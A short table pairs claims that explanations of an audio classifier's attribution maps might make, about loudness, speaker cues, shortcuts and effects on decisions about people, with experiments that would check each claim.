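| "Loudness mattered here." | Change only the loudness, first in this stretch and then by the same amount elsewhere. |
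| "Making this louder would raise the score." | Run the model on several slightly louder versions. |
| "The model relies on the speaker, not the recording conditions." | Train a classifier on the silences, and test the original model on recordings from other places and equipment. |
| "The model has learned this shortcut." | Add the suspected cue to recordings with other labels, and remove it from those that have it. |
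| "Other models trained the same way use this evidence too." | Retrain with several random seeds, and compare how the models respond to the same masked recordings. |
| "The map helps people judge the model." | Compare people who see the real map with people who see a placebo, such as a map of loudness. |
| "This explains the decision about a person." | Document how the score affected the decision and what else counted, and test any cue that the explanation names. |
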